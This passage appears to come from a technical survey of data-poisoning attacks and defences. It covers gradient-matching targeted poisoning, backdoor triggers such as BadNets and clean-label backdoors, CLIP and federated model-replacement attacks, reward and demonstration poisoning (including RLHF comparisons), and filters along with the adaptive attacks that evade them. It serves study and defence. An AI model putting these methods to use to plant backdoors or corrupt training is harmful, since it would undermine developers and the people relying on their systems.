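$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g\big\rangle.$$

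Any step for which the inner product is positive brings the model closer to misclassifying the target, whether or not the target is in the data. So the attacker takes $P$ correctly labelled images from the class $y_{\text{adv}}$ and looks for small changes $\Delta_i$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; g_p(\Delta)\big\rangle}{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\;\|g_p(\Delta)\|}, \qquad g_p(\Delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

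The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because gradient sizes vary enormously during training. They also keep $\theta$ fixed at the parameters of one clean, trained model, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training and needs only the images to be poisoned.

Gradients aligned at one $\theta$ are not guaranteed to stay aligned at the other values that training passes through. In a test on CIFAR-10, however, the average cosine between the training gradient and the attacker's gradient stayed positive throughout the poisoned run, whereas in a clean run it turned negative after the first phase.

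On ImageNet, the attack made a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. It altered 0.05% of the training images (roughly 600) and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Making the poison took under four hours on one graphics processor, while the researchers estimated that *MetaPoison* would need over 500 days. They averaged over ten targets per experiment, so the percentages are rough. They also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they could not inspect, by poisoning 0.1% of the images with pixel changes of up to 32. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one.

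Feature collision almost always fails under similar conditions. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time, compared with 90% for their own attack, gradient matching. Most developers train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of their images, which reduced gradient matching's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. Applying the same transformations while making the poison raised it to 91.25%.

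### The 2021 benchmark

This sensitivity turned out to be general. The benchmark paper *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) reproduced several attacks under their original conditions, where feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When the victim used the most common optimiser and randomly transformed the training images, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. If the target photograph was mirrored at test time, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time. Some of the supposedly clean-label images were also so distorted that a checker would have rejected them.

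Their benchmark limits each pixel's change to 8 and uses randomly chosen targets and classes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can alter 1% of the data. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Transfer" means the victim trains only the last layer.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, network known | CIFAR-10, transfer, network unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
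| Feature collision | 22.0 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Convex polytope | 33.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85.0 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44.0 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26.0 | 32.0 |

The two later attacks in the table regained much of the lost effectiveness. Bullseye polytope, which places the target near the centre of the poisoned images' features, works very well when the attacker has the victim's exact network but badly otherwise. The from-scratch CIFAR-10 results average over three network designs, only one of which the attacker has seen, while the TinyImageNet attacker knows the design. This probably explains much of the gap between 2.3% and 44%.

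Gradient matching can partly make up for not knowing the target network's design. When Geiping and colleagues made the poison using six networks, two of each design, their average success rate on the CIFAR-10 benchmark rose from about 30% to 41%. Nearly all of the gain came from the design that the original attack had hardly affected, where the success rate rose from 8% to 35%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate at 1%. Success rates changed a lot, with no consistent trend, and the ranking of two attacks reversed. Many earlier comparisons between attacks used equal poisoning rates on datasets of different sizes, so they are poor evidence of which attack is stronger.

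### Why a network learns a backdoor

An attack on one photograph may fail if the camera angle changes. A backdoor avoids this problem because it works on any input with the trigger.

A simplified classifier shows why a network picks up the trigger so readily. Let $z$ be 1 if an image contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let the model's probability for the attacker's chosen class be

$$q = \sigma\big(w^\top\varphi(x) + v z\big),$$

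where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The attacker adds images of other classes that contain the trigger and carry the chosen label. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative of the total training loss with respect to the trigger's weight $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = -\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} (1 - q_j).$$

Clean images have $z = 0$ and drop out of the sum, so only the poisoned images affect $v$, and each one pushes it upwards. The push is close to its maximum while the model still predicts the image's true class instead of the attacker's label, as it will at first because the rest of the picture points to the true class. The poisoned images also pull on $w$, but thousands of clean images of the same kind pull it the other way. Raising $v$ is the only way to fit the poisoned images without misclassifying clean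 ones.

The same formula explains why the model stays accurate on clean inputs. Without the trigger, $vz$ is zero however large $v$ has become, so the backdoor does not affect the answer. The formula also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set because adding clean data does not reduce $v$.

### Backdoors with wrong labels

A real network has to learn to detect the trigger, because it is not given $z$ directly. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, found that it does. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, some of which had a few extra bright pixels in one corner, and identified first-layer filters that responded to those pixels. In a traffic-sign network, they found neurons near the output that became active only when the trigger was present.

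Using a single bright pixel as the trigger, the researchers tested all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of test images with the trigger, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough. For traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the sticker, the network classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

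The backdoor partly survived retraining. After Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of the backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, it was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network that started without the backdoor was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate, respectively.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training process, so they did not need to limit the number of poisoned examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the other training data and can add only a few images. They added 57 images of faces with a particular pair of sunglasses, all labelled as one person, to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. This poisoning rate of about 0.01% was enough to make the network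 identify more than 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as that person. The sunglasses could be faint in the training images, as long as they appeared at full strength at test time.

Chen and colleagues needed only five poisoned images when the "trigger" was one whole photograph with slight random noise. This attack works only on near-copies of that photograph, so it is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor.

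Another way to plant a backdoor is to change nothing but labels. Zhao and colleagues describe a method called FLIP that does this.

### Clean-label backdoors

Anyone who looks at a poisoned image from the attacks by Gu and Chen can see that its label is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether the wrong labels are necessary. On CIFAR-10, 75 mislabelled images (0.15% of the training set) were enough for a very effective backdoor. The obvious clean-label version, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class, mostly failed. Even with the trigger on 1,250 of the class's 5,000 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

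The formula for $v$ explains this failure. If the model already recognises the bird in an image, $q_j$ is close to 1 and the image has little effect on the trigger's weight. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. They either used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class or added a small perturbation that misleads classifiers. The perturbed images still looked correctly labelled, and 75 of them gave a success rate above 50% for half the classes.

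To check the explanation, they measured the loss on the poisoned images during training. It was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the network was relying on the trigger and had never learned to recognise the images properly.

A visible patch in one corner would still look odd, and random cropping could remove it. A fainter patch in all four corners solved both problems, but the attacker needed at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the data. Showing the patch at full strength at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100% whenever the faint patch had worked more than 20% of the time.

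These attacks did poorly in the benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the clean-label backdoor with 86% success under conditions taken from the original work, but it succeeded only 1% of the time when they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, even with 500 poisoned images. The success rate of a related method, which hides the trigger by making ordinary-looking images collide in feature space with images that contain it, dropped from 69% to 2.7%. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark's limit on pixel changes also applies to the trigger in the training images, which leaves the network very little to learn from, a problem that backdoors with wrong labels don't have.

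### Spare capacity as the condition for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a backdoor is possible at all. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers the learner can choose from, $h^*$ the correct one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of real inputs. The learner can memorise $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ separate sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

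$$\hat h(x) = b_i \;\text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

The largest such $k$ is the memorisation capacity, which measures how much a classifier can learn about inputs that never occur naturally while still classifying every natural input correctly. For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of inputs the attacker can produce by adding a trigger.

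In a linear classifier this is easy to see. Suppose that the inputs have $d$ coordinates but real data lie in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions. Pick a trigger $\eta$ at right angles to that subspace and to the correct weights $w^*$, and use the weights $w^* + c\,\eta$. For a real input $x$,

$$(w^* + c\,\eta)^\top x = w^{*\top}x, \qquad (w^* + c\,\eta)^\top (x + \eta) = w^{*\top}x + c\,\|\eta\|^2.$$

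The first score is the same as before, and a large enough $c$ pushes the second to whichever side the attacker wants. The capacity here is at least $d - s$. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the real data lie.

If real data instead fill a solid region, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity. Any other boundary would misclassify some real inputs, and those errors would be detectable. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even then. For example, if the inputs lie on a line and a classifier can change its answer more often than the task requires, it can use two extra changes to label one point differently from its neighbours.

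Manoj and Blum proved that a capacity of at least one is both necessary and sufficient for a backdoor, as they define it, and that a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\Big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the failure rate the attacker will accept, $\delta$ is the chance that the attack goes wrong, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear, so the poisoning rate can be as close to zero as one likes.

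The theorem assumes a learner that fits all its training data perfectly, including the poison. It also concerns what a class of models could represent, whereas training finds only some of those models. It greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. The VC dimension of a deep network generally grows at least in line with its number of parameters, which may be in the millions, yet Chen and colleagues needed only 57 images. The theory is more useful for explaining why large networks are so vulnerable to backdoors. They have far more capacity than their tasks require, and natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

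### Subpopulation attacks

Some attackers want neither a single error nor general damage. They might want a face-recognition system to fail on one group of people, for example. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe such an attack with a filter $F$, which equals 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. The attacker wants to maximise the rise in error within the group,

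$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\neq y\} - \mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{clean}}(x)\neq y\} \;\big|\; F(x) = 1\big],$$

while keeping the same quantity for $F(x) = 0$ close to zero. If $F$ selects a single input, this is a targeted attack, and if it selects everything, it is an availability attack.

The attacker can define the group by known attributes, such as age, or by clustering images in a network's feature space. In the simplest attack, the attacker then takes members of the group from a separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. Kearns and Li's argument about rare inputs also applies here, since a small group has few clean examples to offset the poisoned ones. The attacker doesn't need to use a trigger or know the exact inputs that the model will see later.

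On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images produced a 74% error rate in one cluster and left accuracy elsewhere about the same. On a face dataset, 29 images raised the error by 50% in one group. Most groups were harder to damage than these two. On census data, adding as many poisoned examples as the group had members raised the error by 46.7 percentage points in the most vulnerable group, but by an average of only 14.8 points across the ten most vulnerable.

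*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that susceptibility still varied widely between groups on the same census data under the best attacks then available, which are stronger than random label flips. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that groups near the decision boundary, where the model is already unsure, are easier to attack.

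## Contrastive, federated and reinforcement learning

The attacks described so far target supervised classifiers, which learn from a fixed dataset whose labels somebody could check. Some other training methods use no labels, no central dataset or no fixed dataset, which changes what an attacker can do.

### Contrastive image-text training

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned images collected from the web. It consists of two networks. One turns an image $a$ into a vector $f(a)$, and the other turns a text $b$ into a vector $g(b)$ of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training lowers

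$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\langle f(a_i),\, g(b_i)\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\langle f(a_i),\, g(b_j)\rangle/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant, plus a similar term that compares each caption with all the images. This moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a new picture, the user writes a short description of each class and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's.

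Nobody checks the captions, so the attacker doesn't need a clean-label attack. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a chosen image with captions that mention the class the attacker wants. Training can fit such a pair by moving the caption's vector instead of the image's, so they used many different captions, because moving one image vector is easier than moving all the caption vectors.

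Poisoning three of the 3 million pairs in CC3M (0.0001%) made the model assign the chosen picture to the attacker's class, one of 1,000, in 40% of attempts. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, poisoning 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoor attacks required more poisoned data, succeeding about 50% of the time with a small patch on 300 different images (0.01% of CC3M). None of the poisoned models was measurably less accurate on clean images.

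Carlini and Terzis attribute these low rates to overfitting, because contrastive models fit their training data much better than new data, and the gap is wider than for supervised classifiers. Their experiments also support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset contained 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Larger networks were more vulnerable, as one with a million parameters never learned the backdoor and one with 30 million always did.

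The paper compares its poisoning rates with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed. Attacks with wrong labels are a fairer comparison, because the paper's captions are also wrong, and Chen and colleagues had already backdoored a supervised face-recognition model at the same rate of 0.01%. The contrastive loss may therefore not make backdoors much easier to plant. The bigger difference is that a wrong caption does not stand out in a dataset full of bad ones. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also points out that many defences are unavailable because they rely on class labels.

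### Sending updates instead of data

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to $m$ participants. Each one trains on its own data and returns an update $u_i$, the change it would make to the parameters. The server then applies the average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i.$$

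If an attacker can only poison the data on a phone, the phone still computes its update honestly from those data. An attacker who controls the phone's software can send any numbers at all, including ones that no dataset would produce. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can then dictate the result. To make the average equal any vector $U$, participant $m$ sends

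$$u_m = mU - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} u_i.$$

To replace the shared model with exactly the backdoored model $\theta^*$, an attacker would need to know everyone else's updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can come close without knowing them, because the honest updates roughly cancel out late in training. The attacker trains $\theta^*$ and sends $m(\theta^* - \theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the current shared model and $m$ is the number of updates being averaged. Averaging then turns the shared model into something close to $\theta^*$.

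They tried this on a system that predicts the next word a user will type. Among 80,000 participants, 8 attackers were enough for 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, whereas attackers who could only poison their data needed 400. However, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a single participant's backdoor can fade over later rounds, and considers model replacement less realistic.

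### Replacing the average

Computer scientists call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine". Several aggregation rules are meant to tolerate a limited number of them. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum compares whole updates. If up to $f$ of the $m$ participants are malicious, it gives each update the score

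$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|u_i - u_j\|^2,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $m-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, and applies only the update with the lowest score. If the score included all the updates, $f-1$ attackers could send very distant ones to shift the overall average, and the last attacker could win by sending exactly that average.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses has, on average, roughly the right direction if $m > 2f+2$ and the honest updates vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. The second condition often fails, and the other two rules have a similar weakness.

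Suppose that 80 honest participants' values for one parameter follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that 20 attackers all send higher values. The median of the 100 values is then the 62.5th percentile of the honest ones, or about $\mu + 0.32\sigma$. A trimmed mean with $\beta = 20$ discards all the attackers' values but also the 20 lowest honest ones, which leaves an average of about $\mu + 0.42\sigma$. More extreme values would not increase either shift, so both rules limit the damage. But if participants' data differ a lot, the shift can easily be larger than the size of a negative $\mu$, and the parameter then moves in the wrong direction. The attackers can repeat this for every parameter in every round.

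Fang, Cao and colleagues designed attacks of this kind in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). The attacks push each parameter in the opposite direction to the one in which it would otherwise have changed. To get past Krum, the attacker sends nearly identical updates, which then count as one another's closest neighbours. The table shows a neural network's percentage error rate on MNIST when the attacker controls 20 of 100 participants.

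| Rule | No attack | Label flips | Adapted attack, only own devices known | Adapted attack, all devices known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

Krum probably did worst because it relies on a single update. In an experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected the malicious update in 34 of 40 rounds.

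These rules also did poorly in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. Under attacks that manipulate updates, average accuracy on MNIST was 62.4% with plain averaging, 58.4% with Krum, 59.1% with the trimmed mean and 72.5% with the median. Krum was much more useful against attacks that begin with poisoned data, lowering their average success rate from 76.7% to 29.1%. Defences generally worked less well when participants' data differed, as it usually does in practice.

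*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which the compromised devices don't have to communicate with each other. Each one computes an honest update and pushes it backwards by a distance estimated from how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds. With 20% of participants compromised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 26 percentage points with median aggregation, 51 with the trimmed mean and 22 with Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates.

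It fell by only 9 points under FLTrust, in which the server compares each update with one it computes from its own small, trusted dataset. FLTrust also had the highest average accuracy against manipulated updates in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Mouri and colleagues object that storing such data on the server goes against the purpose of federated learning.

### How many participants an attacker can control

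Most of these results depend on an attacker who controls about a fifth of the participants. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They consider 0.1% of participants a practical upper limit for an attacker who poisons data, and 0.01% for one who has to break into the devices and alter updates.

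At those levels, even plain averaging lost fairly little accuracy under availability attacks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. The largest drop on any of the three datasets was 10 points. With the existing robust rules, most attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point even when 1% of participants were compromised. Capping the length of each update worked about as well as the more complicated rules. Krum, however, reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

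This is good evidence that availability attacks are not a serious threat to systems with millions of users. It is weaker evidence about backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 attackers among 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, but tested them against plain averaging with no cap on updates. In a group of 20 hospitals, one compromised member is 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such a compromise is unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software, but that is a reason to trust the members rather than the aggregation rule. Large language models may bring further problems, since *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that robust aggregation is often unstable on their updates.

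### Poisoned rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase those rewards, so an attacker can change its behaviour by corrupting them.

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of a few options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Suppose treatment A works 80% of the time and treatment B 60%, and a success earns a reward of 1. An attacker who wants the learner to prefer B changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner tries A. A standard algorithm called UCB1 favours options that have paid well or that it has rarely tried. With these false rewards, the expected number of times it tries A in $T$ rounds is at most

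$$\frac{8 \ln T}{0.6^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Over a million rounds, that comes to about 311 corrupted rewards, or about 0.03% of the total, which is enough to make the learner choose the worse treatment almost every time. Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that similar attacks work on common bandit algorithms even if the attacker does not know the true average rewards, and that the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

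The attack requires little tampering because the learner's choices determine what data it collects. A supervised model keeps receiving clean examples whatever it has learned, but a bandit learner that avoids A gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake.

When actions have lasting consequences, a false reward also affects earlier decisions. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, multiplied by a discount factor just below 1. With a factor of 0.99, a false reward of 10 adds about 3.7 to the value of an action that reliably leads to it 100 steps later. The attacker can change behaviour even in situations where every reward is genuine. In RLHF, the rewards come from a model trained on human comparisons, so poisoning the comparisons can corrupt the rewards.

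### Poisoned demonstrations

Developers can train a policy without rewards by having it copy an expert. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning, with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested a clean-label backdoor on policies for a simulated car-racing game with five possible actions. The attack left all the actions unchanged but added a small red patch to some of the images in which the demonstrator had accelerated.

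Poisoning 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the dataset, was enough for nearly complete control. In one set of runs, the poisoned policies accelerated in 96% of the images with the patch, compared with 31% for clean policies. Their average reward in ordinary driving was 839, against 841 without poisoning, so a developer who looked only at the reward would not have noticed the poisoning. The average reward stayed largely stable until the patch was on 70–80% of the acceleration images.

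This result is much better than what Turner and colleagues got by simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled photographs. One likely reason is that a single frame is often not enough to determine what the driver should do, so the patch helps the network predict the action.

A driving policy's actions also affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to others. Kalra and colleagues let the attacker show the patch 100 times per run. Showing it at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. When the attacker waited until the policy was very confident about some other action, such as turning in a sharp bend, the average fell to about −4,700, with large variation between runs. The study covers only one simple game, and the demonstrations came from another trained policy rather than from people.

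### Attackers who respond to the learner

The bandit attacker alters only a few hundred rewards because it can see when the learner tries treatment A. Someone who had to name the rounds in advance would waste most of the budget. Federated attackers have a similar advantage, since they receive the current model whenever the server selects them. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, describe this kind of attack for any learner that updates its parameters after each new data point $z_t$:

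$$\theta_{t+1} = F(\theta_t, z_t).$$

With probability $\varepsilon$, $z_t$ comes from the attacker, who may choose it after seeing every previous step. Otherwise, it comes from the clean distribution. The attacker's task is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the learner's parameters are the state, the poisoned points are the actions and the damage is the reward.

Many guarantees for a fixed dataset do not cover this attacker because they rely on chance. They typically have the form: for every poisoned dataset $D'$ within the budget,

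$$\Pr_\omega\big[\text{error}(D', \omega) \le B\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\omega$ stands for the random choices made during training. The attacker has to choose $D'$ before $\omega$ is known. An online attacker sees part of $\omega$ first and can exploit the unlucky outcomes that the guarantee treats as rare.

A deterministic guarantee that holds for every dataset in every order would still cover any sequence the attacker sends, provided that the clean data do not depend on the model. In the bandit example the clean data do depend on the model, so there is no fixed clean dataset to compare with. Such guarantees also usually apply to one finished model and a fixed number of poisoned examples, whereas an online learner is used while it is still learning, and the number of poisoned examples keeps growing.

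Filters can be vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a learner estimates an average whose true value is 0, accepts only points within a distance $r$ of its current estimate, and moves a small step towards each accepted point. For simplicity, let every honest point equal 0. If 30% of the points are poisoned and the attacker must fix one value in advance, the best choice is $r$, and the estimate settles near $0.3r$. An attacker who sees the estimate can always send a point just inside the limit, at $\theta_t + r$. The pulls balance when $0.7\,\theta = 0.3\,r$, so the estimate settles near $0.43r$. If more than half the points are poisoned, the estimate eventually moves so far that the filter rejects the honest points, and the attacker can then move it any distance. Bose and colleagues derive a certificate that allows for attackers who adapt in this way, though so far they can compute it only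 for simple learners.

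## Filtering the data and inspecting the trained model

A developer who suspects poisoning can remove suspicious examples before training, called sanitisation, or examine the trained model for signs of a backdoor. Both methods require the developer to guess how poison differs from ordinary data, and an attacker who knows the guess can try to design poison that doesn't fit it.

### Scoring each example

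The simplest filters score every example and discard the highest-scoring few per cent of each class, and developers train the model on the rest. They usually have no clean data for comparison, so the poison affects the scores too.

The sphere filter scores an example by its distance from the centre of its class,

$$\|x-\mu_y\|,$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average of all inputs labelled $y$. It assumes that an attacker has to place poison far from the centre to do much harm. The slab filter considers only the line that joins the two class centres and measures how far along it an example lies from its own centre:

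$$\big|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\big|.$$

It assumes that this is the direction in which poison does its damage.

Suppose the inputs have 1,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class centres are 4 apart. A typical example is about 31.6 from its own centre, because small deviations in 1,000 directions add up. A typical example with a flipped label is about 31.9 from the centre of its new class, so the sphere filter can hardly separate it from correctly labelled examples. But it is about 4 standard deviations from that centre along the line between the two centres, so the slab filter will usually catch it. A point far out at right angles to that line passes the slab filter but not the sphere filter. Developers can use both filters, and researchers have proved a limit on the damage an attacker can then do, which a later section explains.

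Nearest-neighbour filters come in two versions. One removes examples that are far from their $k$ nearest neighbours, assuming that poisoned examples are isolated. The other removes an example if most of its neighbours have a different label, assuming that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in every neighbourhood. The label version can also use a network's features to find neighbours. A feature-collision image labelled "dog" looks like a dog but has the features of a fish, so most of its neighbours are labelled "fish". *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour filter, deep k-NN, for use against feature collision and the convex polytope attack.

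The loss filter trains a model on the full training set and removes the examples it fits worst. It works only if the model fits the poisoned examples worse than the clean ones, which is doubtful even for a straight line. In the twelve-point regression, the poisoned point's error was barely larger than the others'. A deep network that memorises its training data may fit poisoned and clean examples equally well.

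### Getting past the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters: the sphere, slab and loss filters, the distance version of the neighbour filter, and one that removes examples far outside the low-dimensional subspace containing most of the data. The defender trained a linear support vector machine after discarding 5% of each class. The attacker could add poison amounting to 3% of the clean data and knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure. Since the attacker might not know which filter the defender would use, the poison had to get past each of the five.

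A few points can have a large effect on the neighbour, subspace and loss filters. An attacker can exploit this by putting many poisoned examples in almost the same place. The examples become one another's close neighbours and shift the subspace towards them, and the model can lower its total loss a good deal by fitting them all at once. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the examples requires few or no extra examples when the model is a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression and the filter accepts a fixed convex region for each class. Apart from rounding the number of copies, any parameters that an attacker can reach with some number of poisoned examples can also be reached with no more examples at only two distinct points, one per class.

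The sphere and slab filters depend on the class centres, which 3% of poison barely moves, so the attacker can treat the filters' limits as fixed and look for the most damaging points inside them. The loss filter is harder to handle because an example's loss depends on the model that the poison produces. Koh and colleagues solved this by choosing the bad parameters in advance. They trained a model on the clean data plus mislabelled test examples to get "decoy" parameters, then searched for poison that would make training produce those parameters and would have a low loss under them. One of their attacks balances gradients in the same way as gradient cancelling, a later method.

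Whichever filter the defender used, the best attack raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to about 24%, and on a dataset of film reviews from 12% to about 29%. One version of the attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron. The attacks did less damage on image data. The error on photographs of dogs and fish rose from 1% to 8%, and the error in telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 hardly changed. The slab filter partly explains the result on digits, because without it 1% of poisoned data raised the error to 4%. The sphere filter was essential on every dataset. Removing the neighbour and subspace filters would have made no difference to the attacker.

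The experiments favoured the attacker in several ways. The models were linear, the attacker could see the test set, and a person reading the poisoned emails might have noticed that their word counts didn't match any sensible text. The loss filter prevented much of the damage when the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or passed over the data only once.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past the filters. Anyone who tested a filter only against those attacks would have concluded that it worked. A fair test has to use an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows the defence and is trying to beat it. In federated learning, Krum likewise looked sound against label flips but failed against an attack designed for it.

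### Clustering a network's activations

These filters mostly address availability attacks. Backdoors are harder to find in the raw data because a small trigger changes a picture far less than ordinary pictures differ from one another. But a network trained on the poisoned data amplifies the trigger, because the trigger is enough to predict the label. Several filters therefore train a network on the suspect data first, then look for poison in its internal representations.

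*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the earliest methods for finding poisoned examples in training data. For each class, the developer records the last hidden layer's activations on every training example, reduces each example's activations to about ten numbers and splits the examples into two clusters. The assumption is that the network gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. For example, when a stop sign has a sticker on it, the network still detects the features of a stop sign and labels it a speed-limit sign only because of the sticker.

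The clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain without the suspect cluster and then classify it with the new model. The new model mostly assigns a clean cluster its original label, but if the cluster contains stop signs that were labelled as speed limits, it tends to classify them as stop signs.

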